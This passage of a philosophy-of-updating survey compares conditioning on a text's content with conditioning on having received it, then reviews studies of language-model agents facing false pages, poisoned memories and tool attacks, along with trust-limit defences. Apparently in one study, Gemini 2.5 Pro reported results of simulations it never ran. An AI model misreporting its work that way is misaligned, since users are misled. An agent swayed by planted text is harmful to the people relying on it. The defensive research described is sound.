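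Jennifer Rose Carr gives a broader reason to question the standard way of scoring update rules. She argues that existing accuracy arguments about updating assume a form of epistemic consequentialism, roughly the view that credences should be judged by their results. Related forms cause problems for other accuracy arguments, including those for obeying the probability axioms. A defender of ordinary conditionalisation could use her argument to reject scoring a rule by the credences it would produce in each state, but would then have to explain why anyone relying on the agent should care about a different score.

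### Total accuracy across learning situations

Meehan and Zhang, in *Bayes Is Back* (2025), concede that ordinary conditionalisation doesn't always maximise expected accuracy. They propose judging a rule by its total expected accuracy across learning situations, which specify what the agent would learn in each state.

They compare only rules that satisfy a condition called global evidential constancy. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, explains it roughly as follows. If E is the strongest proposition the agent learns, the credence the rule prescribes in H must not depend on the state in which the agent learned E, or on what else it could have learned. Ordinary conditionalisation satisfies this condition because p(H | E) depends only on the prior, H and E. Conditioning on receipt doesn't, because the credence it prescribes depends on which other states would have led the agent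 to learn E.

Meehan and Zhang prove that, among rules that satisfy the condition, conditionalisation has the highest total expected accuracy across all learning situations, including opaque ones. Beddor states the theorem only for situations where everything the agent learns is true.

A rule can have the best total score and still score worse than another rule in a particular situation. Suppose, for example, that a library is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an agent learns either the truth about it or nothing. There are four possible learning situations. The table gives expected Brier scores for "the library is safe", including those for a rule that lowers the agent's credence to 0.3 whenever it learns nothing.

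| When the agent learns the truth | Ordinary conditionalisation | Dropping to 0.3 after learning nothing | Conditioning on receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only if the library is safe | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Only if the library is unsafe | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Never | 0.250 | 0.290 | 0.250 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.250 |

Ordinary conditionalisation keeps the agent's credence that a library is safe at 0.5 when it learns nothing. A rule that lowers the credence to 0.3 does better if the agent learns the truth only about safe libraries, because learning nothing then means that the library is unsafe. But if the agent learns the truth only about unsafe libraries, that rule loses more than it gained in the first case. Conditioning on receipt has the best total, but after the agent learns nothing it sets the credence to 0, 1 or 0.5 depending on the situation. Global evidential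 constancy excludes it because it requires the same response to the same evidence in every situation.

The general result is easy to see if there are finitely many states and every way of assigning a true proposition to each state counts once. Fix a proposition E and a state where E is true. The number of learning situations in which the agent would learn E there is the same whichever such state we choose, because what it would learn in the other states can vary freely. Call this number N. If a rule prescribes credences Rₑ after E in every situation, its total expected inaccuracy is

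N × Σ Σ p(s) × I(Rₑ, s), summed over every E and over the states s where E is true

For each E, this is lowest when Rₑ is p(· | E), which means that across the whole collection of situations, E arrives equally often in every state where it is true. This is coarsening at random, the condition under which conditioning on content gives the right credences.

The result therefore depends on giving the situations equal weight, and an agent often has reason to weight them unequally. Suppose it thinks that nine times out of ten it would learn the truth only about safe libraries, and otherwise only about unsafe ones. The rule that drops to 0.3 then has an average score of 0.065, compared with 0.125 for ordinary conditionalisation. Global evidential constancy also needs its own defence. Beddor presents it as a possible limit on which rules an agent can use, since conditioning on receipt may require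 certainty about something the agent has not learned and may have no reason to suspect. This is plausible for the person deceived by the demon, but much less so for an agent with a record of how its search engine behaves.

False documents are a worse problem for this defence. If the agent could learn any proposition in any state, true or false, and every assignment still counted once, each E would arrive equally often in all states. The sum for each E would then run over every state, so the best credences after any input would be the prior, and by this standard the agent should ignore everything it reads. The argument therefore supports conditioning on the content only if the content is sure to be true, and an agent that knows its sources plant documents can't assume that.

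### Initial priors and total evidence

So far, the agent has updated its current credences on each new piece of evidence. Some philosophers prefer a rule called ur-prior conditionalisation. An ur-prior represents an agent's credences before it has any evidence about the world. Under this rule, the agent's credences at every later time should equal its ur-prior conditional on its total evidence at that time.

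Ur-prior conditionalisation could help an agent that has stored a false claim. Under ordinary conditionalisation, the agent can never lower its credence in the claim once that credence reaches 1. But if the agent can decide that the claim was never part of its evidence, it can go back to its ur-prior and condition on the remaining evidence. This requires some way of deciding what counts as evidence.

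Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that an accuracy argument can't easily support this rule. Any such argument depends on the assumption that it is rational for an agent to be certain, independently of all empirical evidence, that its evidence will always consist of truths and that it will always have perfect introspective access to its evidence. Das argues that this assumption is incompatible with evidence externalism, which he understands as the view that an agent's evidence may entail substantial claims about the external world. If seeing a hand can give someone the evidence that she has a hand, it is hard to see why she should be certain, before any experience, that she will always be able to tell when she has this evidence.

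Das thinks the prospects for an accuracy argument are bleak even without externalism. Zendejas Medina believes his distinction between plans for E and plans for learning E also answers Das, though he doesn't work this out.

The assumption about truth is particularly unsuitable for an agent that counts the content of retrieved pages as evidence, because the agent would have to be certain from the start that no page will ever mislead it. Both assumptions are much more reasonable if the agent counts as evidence only the fact that it received a given text, provided it reads the text correctly.

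### Reliability instead of expectation

The accuracy arguments discussed so far calculate expected accuracy using the agent's own prior, which may be badly wrong. Beddor starts from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it is formed in a way that tends to produce true beliefs in relevantly similar situations. He extends it to credences by defining the reliability of an updating process as the average accuracy of the credences it produces across those situations:

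reliability of P = (1 / n) × Σ A(P(w), w), summed over the n relevantly similar situations w

Here P(w) stands for the credences that the process produces in w, and A for their accuracy. This average equals the process's expected accuracy for an agent whose prior, u, gives each of the n situations a credence of 1/n. Greaves and Wallace's theorem holds for any prior, including u. So if the possible evidence is true and forms a partition, then among processes that always respond to the same evidence in the same way, the most reliable is to conditionalise u on the evidence.

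Beddor also proves that u is the most reliable prior. An agent whose prior is u should therefore conditionalise its own prior, but the most reliable process for an agent with a different prior is still to conditionalise u. In his example, it is raining in 90% of the similar situations where someone looks outside and it appears to be raining. An agent whose own prior leads it to a credence of 0.91 in rain comes close to the most reliable response. An agent that expects the future to be unlike the past will do badly by conditionalising its own prior, although it expects to do well.

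Beddor's measure gives a clearer verdict on the manipulated labelling site, where an agent that trusted the labels moved to 0.9 after "safe" instead of 0.545. The agent did as well as it could by its own prior, but its process was unreliable by this measure if half of the libraries in relevantly similar situations are safe.

The verdict depends on which situations count as relevantly similar, and Beddor leaves this open. They might be those close to the agent's actual situation, or those where conditions are normal for its way of forming beliefs. Reliabilists sometimes choose normal conditions because those exclude deceiving demons. But if normal conditions also exclude fraudsters, an agent that believes a planted page may count as having used a reliable process. If an agent knows about planted pages, the relevant situations clearly need to include ones with planted pages.

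Beddor's argument also doesn't settle the dispute with Schoenfield. It derives ordinary conditionalisation only where evidence is true and forms a partition, and Schoenfield's rule gives the same results there. Where the possible evidence overlaps, Beddor notes that the most reliable process is to condition on having received the evidence, unless there is some reason to accept a restriction such as Meehan and Zhang's. He doesn't decide whether to accept such a restriction.

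### Whether a planted page's content is evidence

Beddor regards the assumption that evidence is true as fairly harmless. On this assumption, the content of a false page can't be evidence, so the agent needs some other evidence to conditionalise on.

Beddor's own example suggests what an agent should condition on. Art sees a blue sculpture in a gallery. The curator tells him that it is really white and lit by blue lamps, but she has confused it with another sculpture. Beddor says that Art's evidence includes the true proposition that the curator told him this. Art should become less confident that the sculpture is blue, because he thinks curators usually know about their exhibits. An agent that treated a planted page in the same way would condition on having received the page.

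An externalist could still claim that a *true* page gives the agent more than this. On one version of the view, evidence is whatever the agent comes to know. An honest page might then give it the evidence that a library is safe, while a planted page with the same words gives it only the evidence that the page describes the library as safe. Conditionalising would make the agent certain in the honest case and leave its credence at, say, 0.545 in the other. But because the text is the same, no program can give the agent different credences in the two cases unless something else in its input distinguishes them. It is also doubtful that an agent that knows some of its sources plant documents would come to know the library was safe by reading the honest page.

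Rescorla's non-factive version of conditionalisation doesn't require evidence to be true, but it gives an agent no reason to become certain of a planted claim.

Treating page content as evidence also distorts an agent's view of how reliable its sources are. Beddor discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who never tests whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. Each day she reads the gauge, believes what it shows, and notes that it was right. At the end of the week she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Beddor answers that her evidence consists only of the readings. If she conditionalises on those, her credence in the gauge's reliability can't rise above what the readings alone support.

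Suppose a site labels libraries "safe" or "unsafe", and is either always right or labels them at random. An agent gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, then reads five labels. Half of all libraries are safe, and a random label is equally likely to be "safe" or "unsafe", so any sequence of five labels is equally probable on both hypotheses. An agent that conditions on having read the labels therefore keeps its credence at 0.5. An agent that also treats each label's content as evidence becomes certain that all five labels are correct. Because a random site would get all five right with a probability of only 1 in 32, this agent's credence that the site is always right rises to 0.97, even though it has not checked any of the labels.

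## How language-model agents treat unreliable inputs

A language-model agent receives all its inputs as text. When it opens a web page, calls a tool or looks up a stored memory, the surrounding software adds the result to the model's prompt, next to the user's request and the model's own earlier output. The prompt may label the source of each passage, but the labels are also text. The model builds its reply from the probabilities it calculates for each possible next word or part of a word. It has no list of credences for researchers to inspect, so they have to choose a way of measuring its credence in a claim before they can find out how far a page has moved it.

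### Stated, calculated and decoded credences

Researchers can estimate the model's credence by asking it for a probability or by calculating one from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. They can also train a small program to decode the credence from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and replying.

A model's stated probabilities may not be consistent with one another. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events and looked for sets of answers that a bookmaker could turn into a Dutch book. One rule they tested is that the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every case should add up to 1. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the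 scenarios. When they asked related questions in one conversation, where the models could see their earlier answers and keep to them, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So a stated credence seems to depend on the current prompt as well as the model, and an agent that starts a new conversation for each subtask may not have a single credence in a claim.

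Researchers who calculate a credence from a model's answers have to count different wordings of the same answer as one. For example, "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are the same answer to the question of when a bridge opened. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sample twelve answers to each question, use a second model to group those that imply each other, and add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.

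*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in games where they had to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's card or strategy. The researchers asked each model for its probability estimates and also trained a linear decoder to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activations. The decoded estimates were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary decoder and used a cruder method.

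A model may not use an estimate that can be decoded from its hidden states. Sobotka and colleagues trained the decoder on the correct answers, so it finds the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can extract. To check that the decoder wasn't making the inference itself, they trained the same kind of formula on the raw facts in the prompt. This formula was nearly as accurate as the decoder at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves, but stayed near chance for harder inferences. They also altered the hidden states to push the estimate in a chosen direction. In the repeated two-player games, this moved the model's choices the expected way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it did so in about 50%.

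The models' actions often did not match their estimates, whether decoded or stated. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by taking the best action according to its decoded estimate. An agent could therefore say that a fraudster's account number is probably not genuine and still send the payment, so a test of how it handles false pages should record both its actions and its statements.

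### When the prompt says how the evidence arises

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models can update correctly. In ProteinWorld, an environment they built, the model has to identify which of eight kinds a fictional protein is. The prompt gives a prior probability for each kind, along with formulas for how probable each measurement is for each kind. The model chooses up to six experiments, sees the results and reports its credences.

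They compared these credences with the correct posterior using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the extra penalty the model's credences would get under the logarithmic score, averaged over the correct posterior, so it is 0 only when the credences match the posterior.

When five models answered without first writing out any reasoning, all of them moved far from the correct posterior after a few results. By the end, their credence in the right answer averaged more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments. Three of the models could also reason at length before answering. When they did, their divergence from the correct posterior was close to 0 however many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

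In a harder version, the correct posterior had no exact formula, so the model needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one unprompted, but when it had no tool for running code, it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and the model's divergence fell close to 0.

Each ProteinWorld measurement is imperfect, but its probability is known for each kind of protein, so the correct posterior comes from conditioning on having received it. These results suggest that current models can follow this receipt rule when told how the source behaves, given enough reasoning or the right tool. But an agent that opens an unfamiliar web page has to work out for itself how probable the page was under each hypothesis.

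The researchers' second test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, comes a little closer to this. The model estimates how likely each answer is for each animal, and the researchers check whether its final credences follow from those estimates. Without reasoning, the credences soon stopped matching the estimates, but with reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The test does not check whether the estimates themselves are accurate.

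### Long interactions

Even reliable evidence can lose its effect as an interaction goes on. In the repeated games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the model had access to the opponent's two possible types and all the opponent's past moves. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, the model's odds that the opponent is the first type should double each time the opponent plays A.

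After each round, the researchers compared the change in the model's log odds with the change Bayes' theorem requires. They measured the correlation between the two across many games and the slope of the line relating them. They needed the slope because a model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation.

In early rounds, the decoded estimates followed Bayesian updating more closely than the stated ones, but both then got worse. The correlation for decoded estimates fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the repeated games, and by the third turn in poker and in the word game. For Llama 3.1 70B in the repeated games, the slope started near 1 and then fell, so the model began to underreact to new moves.

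The prompt contained the full history throughout, so missing records don't explain the decline. By round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's hidden states, and the moves in the middle were the hardest. An agent may therefore keep a complete transcript and still fail to use all of it. However, the models had to name their next action without writing out any reasoning, and reasoning made a large difference in tests by Filbry and colleagues.

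### Search results that the model has to judge

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an agent that estimates the probability of real events by searching the web. At each step, the agent writes a short summary with a probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy compared this running estimate with an explicit use of Bayes' theorem:

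new log odds = log odds before searching + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

Each λ represents the results of one search. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical those results would be if the event were going to happen (r₁) and, separately, if it were not (r₀). λ is the logarithm of (r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5). The factor α reduces the weight of every search, because results that depend on each other would otherwise count more than once.

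This is close to the receipt rule. The ratings concern how likely the agent was to find such text, and in most versions they take into account what it searched for. Murphy reports the results for 80 questions on a scale called the Brier Index, and they convert to these ordinary Brier scores:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Starting probability, without searching | 0.136 |
| Explicit update, rating the search results alone | 0.136 |
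| Explicit update, also using the query and the agent's summary of evidence | 0.123 |
| Best explicit update, using shortened search results and earlier ones too | 0.117 |
| The agent's own running estimate | 0.088 |

The agent's own estimate did much better than the explicit updates, even though Murphy tuned α on the same questions. The best explicit version used an α of 0.35, so search results rated four times as typical of one outcome as of the other multiplied the odds by only 1.6. When the ratings used the full text of all earlier searches without the agent's summary, the best α was 0, which means ignoring the searches.

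This is consistent with the theorem that conditioning on receipt maximises expected accuracy, because the theorem assumes that the agent uses its own probabilities for each input, and a typicality rating is only a rough substitute for those. Asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio was even worse, because its answers were inflated and often favoured the wrong outcome. For web text, the hard part of applying the receipt rule appears to be estimating how probable the text was. A model's overall judgement may use information that its explicit ratings miss.

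That overall judgement doesn't behave like conditionalisation either. In one run that Murphy describes, an agent was forecasting whether a map website would adopt a new name for the Gulf of Mexico. Its probability stayed at 0.65 for seven steps, then dropped to 0.28 when it submitted its forecast. It had found nothing new, but only then combined two concerns from its earlier searches. The drop was in the right direction, because the site did not adopt the name in time. Five runs on the same question gave forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.20, partly because they had searched for different things.

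Some of the web pages in this experiment may well have been false, but Murphy didn't vary or measure their reliability, so the comparison can't show whether the agent gives less weight to less reliable pages.

### Training a model to rely on what it retrieves

Hu and colleagues train models to search more effectively. Their theory makes the strong assumption that once a model has retrieved a text, what it writes depends on that text and not on what it believed before. They call this an idealisation and accept that real models may keep favouring what they already believe.

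The formula for the ideal update multiplies each prior credence by the probability of the model's observation given that answer and the search. In form, this is conditioning on receipt. The trained system instead puts the retrieved text in the prompt and uses the model's resulting answer probabilities as its new credences, without ever estimating the observation probabilities in the formula. A model that grounded its answers entirely in the text would repeat the text's answer, which amounts to conditioning on the content.

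During training, the model earns a reward for a search if the results make it more confident of the correct answer:

reward = ln(credence in the correct answer with the results) − ln(credence without them)

The reward equals the improvement in the logarithmic score. Hu and colleagues also considered rewarding any reduction in uncertainty, but saw that this could reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 in the right answer and 0.6 in a wrong one, then reads a false page and moves to 0.1 and 0.9. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, falls by 0.35, so it would earn a positive reward under that alternative, but the reward they use is −1.39.

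A three-billion-parameter model trained with the reward answered an average of 34.6% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 29.9% when trained on final answers alone. A larger version reached 39.1%, against 36.9% for the best competing method. The reward penalises searches that mislead the model, but only during training, when the researchers know the right answers. If nearly all the training documents are true, the model gets little practice at discounting false ones. Hu and colleagues mention misleading and poisoned text as a source of negative rewards, but their main experiments test ordinary question answering and don't measure how the trained model responds to such text.

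### Statements that conflict

A memory system could instead attach a reliability to each statement. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built one that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer. When a new statement with reliability r gives the value W, the system assigns the statement probability r if W is true, divides the remaining 1 − r among the other values, and applies Bayes' theorem.

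On part of LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, Bayesian updating did no better than keeping the latest statement. A language model judge marked 69.6% of the answers correct with Bayesian updating and 72.5% without it. Singh attributes this to the conversations containing few contradictions and the system assigning every statement the same reliability. In a simulation with conflicting statements, Bayesian updating identified the true value 67% of the time when all statements were assigned the same reliability, and 100% of the time when the assigned reliabilities matched how trustworthy the statements were. Keeping the latest statement scored about 74% in both cases.

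Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. The next test used 60 invented scenarios of five types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Type of scenario | Latest statement | Most frequent statement | Weighted by wording | Model reading all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with some noise | 42 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
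| Conflict between statements of different reliability | 25 | 0 | 100 | 83 |
| Fact that changes without any noise | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Fact that changed only recently | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| True value hedged, false value asserted confidently | 42 | 50 | 0 | 17 |

The last column is the most direct evidence here of how a model treats conflicting text without help. The model did well when the more confident statement was true and badly when it was false, which suggests that the model judged reliability largely by tone. The samples are small. If the scenarios were evenly divided, 83% is ten out of twelve and 17% is two out of twelve. Singh also wrote the scenarios so that confidence and truth went together in four of the five types, which favours judging by tone.

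### Limiting trust by origin

Confident wording is easy to fake. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative tone, the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore limits how much reliability a statement can get from its wording, with a separate limit for each channel through which statements arrive, such as the user or the open web.

Attacks on memory are a real problem. Singh cites a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues in which planting malicious records in agents' memories succeeded 76.8% of the time. Singh's own test was a simulation of a simpler attack. The memory held four trusted statements of a fact, and an attacker then added false ones through a channel with a limit of 0.2. The table shows how often the memory ended up with the false value:

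| Way of updating | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Limit trust by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defence held for channels with a limit of 0.5 or less, however many statements they carried, and failed above about 0.55. Singh's formula explains why. If a fact has only two possible values, a statement with reliability 0.2 multiplies the odds on its claim by 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4. The fifty false statements failed because the system counted each one as evidence against its own claim. Above 0.5, each statement counts slightly in favour of its claim, and enough of them will outweigh the trusted statements. If the four trusted statements each had a reliability of 0.95, fifty false ones would outweigh them once the limit passed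 0.56, close to the figure Singh reports.

Under the formula, 0.5 also appears to be a safe limit only when there are two possible values. With ten equally probable values, a statement with reliability 0.2 makes its value 2.25 times as probable relative to any other, because a random guess would be right only a tenth of the time. Twenty-six false statements would then outweigh four trusted ones with a reliability of 0.95. A more robust limit would depend on the number of possible values, so that statements from an untrusted channel would never count in favor of the value they state.

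This also helps explain the defence's main drawback, because a system that treats a true correction as evidence that the correction is false does worse than one that ignores it. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy on the conflict scenarios fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest type.

The defence also fails if a false statement reaches memory through a trusted tool and takes on that tool's high limit. In Singh's simulation, such attacks succeeded every time, but failed when the system tracked the statement's original source and applied that source's lower limit. Singh did not build a general way to do this, and says that tracking origins through every tool is the hard part. The simulation also assumed that every channel already had the right limit. In a small trial with a coding assistant, a false statement from the web changed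 the answers of a system that simply stored and retrieved text, but not those of the system with limits.

These limits bring the system closer to the receipt rule, because its beliefs now depend on a statement's source as well as its content. But the system still treats every statement as independent, so when the limits allow a statement to count as evidence for its own claim, each copy from the same party adds more support.

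### Discounting agreement between connected sources

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a design that deals with agreement directly. It stores each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and how easily it can be manipulated. A filter blocks large changes to easily manipulated beliefs when there is little evidence for the change.

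When several agents or sources agree, Li and colleagues' system multiplies the influence of that agreement by a number between 0 and 1. The number falls if the sources are connected, offer little evidence, seem to be coordinating or all belong to one group. This is a reasonable way to handle copies of a page, which add nothing to the original. Murphy's factor α serves a similar purpose, but it reduces the weight of every search equally, whether or not the pages share an origin. Li and colleagues don't say how to calculate their number from these signs, so their proposal doesn't determine how much three agreeing pages should count.

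A prototype filter was tested on two kinds of attack. In 1,013 cases involving deceptive text and images, a language model judged 67.9% of a model's responses unsafe without the filter and 8.2% with it. The filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 cases involving attacks through tools and memory, agents without the filter chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time. With the filter, no attacks succeeded and the agents could still use every safe tool.

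These figures are for the whole prototype and don't isolate the effect of the discount for connected sources. They also count unsafe responses and blocked attacks, and a filter can improve both counts without making the agent's credences more accurate. Li and colleagues describe the filter as non-Bayesian and call the results preliminary.

### What summaries and memories lose

Long transcripts take a lot of compute to process, so agents often replace them with summaries or short notes. If a note reads "the library is safe" without naming a source, the agent can condition only on its memory containing that note, not on having received the original text. The note could have come from any of several sources.

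Suppose an agent checks software libraries, half of which are safe. It uses its own scanner for half of its checks and a manipulated website for the other half. The scanner labels 90% of safe libraries and 10% of unsafe ones "safe", while the website labels 60% of safe libraries and 50% of unsafe ones "safe". The agent knows all this, but its notes may or may not record which source it used.

| How the agent uses its notes | Expected Brier score |
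|---|---|
| Conditions on the label and its source | 0.169 |
| Conditions on the label alone, having lost the source | 0.199 |
| Ignores the notes | 0.250 |
| Treats each label as true | 0.275 |

An agent that no longer knows which source each note came from can still use its notes by averaging over the possible sources. It is less accurate than if it knew the sources, because it trusts the website's labels too much and the scanner's too little. Treating every label as true is worse than having no notes.

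Losing track of sources also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the agent at first thought that both sources were right 90% of the time, and later learns about the manipulation. If its notes record which source gave each label, its credence after a "safe" label falls from 0.9 to 0.55 for the website and stays at 0.9 for the scanner. If they don't, its credence after any "safe" label falls to 0.71, which is too high for the website and too low for the scanner.

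An ordinary forecasting test may not reveal this problem. Murphy compared an agent that kept its full history with one that kept only its latest summary, action and result, on 100 new questions. The agent with the shorter record scored 2.4 points higher on the Brier Index, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 4.4, so it is unclear which was better. Shortening search results from an average of 7,571 characters to 798 also did not visibly harm the explicit updates. Summaries can help by removing distractions. In these tests, the agent also never learned later that one of its sources was unreliable.

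A summary can lose information about the alternatives the agent was considering. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) studies agents that pass an answer from one step to the next. If the first step passes on only its answer, the next step may treat a guess as a fact. The paper's method passes on several weighted candidate answers, along with some of the numbers from the model's hidden states. The next step adjusts the weights as new evidence arrives.

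Shi and colleagues tested two models on four sets of questions, and the method gave the most accurate answers in all eight combinations. On a set of yes/no questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.83 with the method, compared with 0.79 with the best alternative. The difference may partly be because most of the alternatives were built to estimate how uncertain an answer is, not to revise it. But they also found that passing on the hidden-state information corrected more errors than passing on the answer probabilities alone.

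Keeping several candidate answers lets an agent revise its choice when a later step finds new evidence about the question, but it doesn't help in the same way with evidence about a source. If a later step finds that one of the pages used to weight the candidates was fake, the agent needs to identify that page and how much it changed the weights.

Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents carry an explicit record of their credences from one conversation to the next, which could prevent the inconsistencies they found between conversations. The record would also need to include the source of each input, or a link to the original text, because a record of credences alone would have the same weakness as the website notes.

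### The missing comparison

None of these seven studies uses a proper scoring rule to directly compare conditioning on an input's content with conditioning on having received it. ProteinWorld specifies how probable each observation is but contains no source that makes false claims. Murphy uses the Brier score on real web pages but doesn't control how reliable they are. Singh varies the reliability of statements but measures only whether the memory's most probable value is correct.

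Counting correct answers often can't distinguish an agent that conditions on an input's content from one that conditions on its receipt. In the first search for a software library, both would guess "safe" after a page saying "safe", and "unsafe" after a page saying the opposite. They would be right equally often, but the expected Brier score is 0.225 for the agent that conditions on content and 0.192 for the one that conditions on receipt.

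A direct test could keep the page the same and change only what the model knows about its source. Suppose half of all libraries are safe, and the model reads that a website labels a library "safe". In one version, researchers tell the model that the site gives this label to 60% of safe libraries and 10% of unsafe ones. In the other, the rates are 60% and 50%. An agent that conditions on the content would become certain that the library is safe in both versions, whereas one that conditions on receipt would have a credence of 0.86 in the first and 0.55 in the second. Researchers could then remove the percentages and let the model learn them from the site's past labels, which is closer to the problem agents face on the web.
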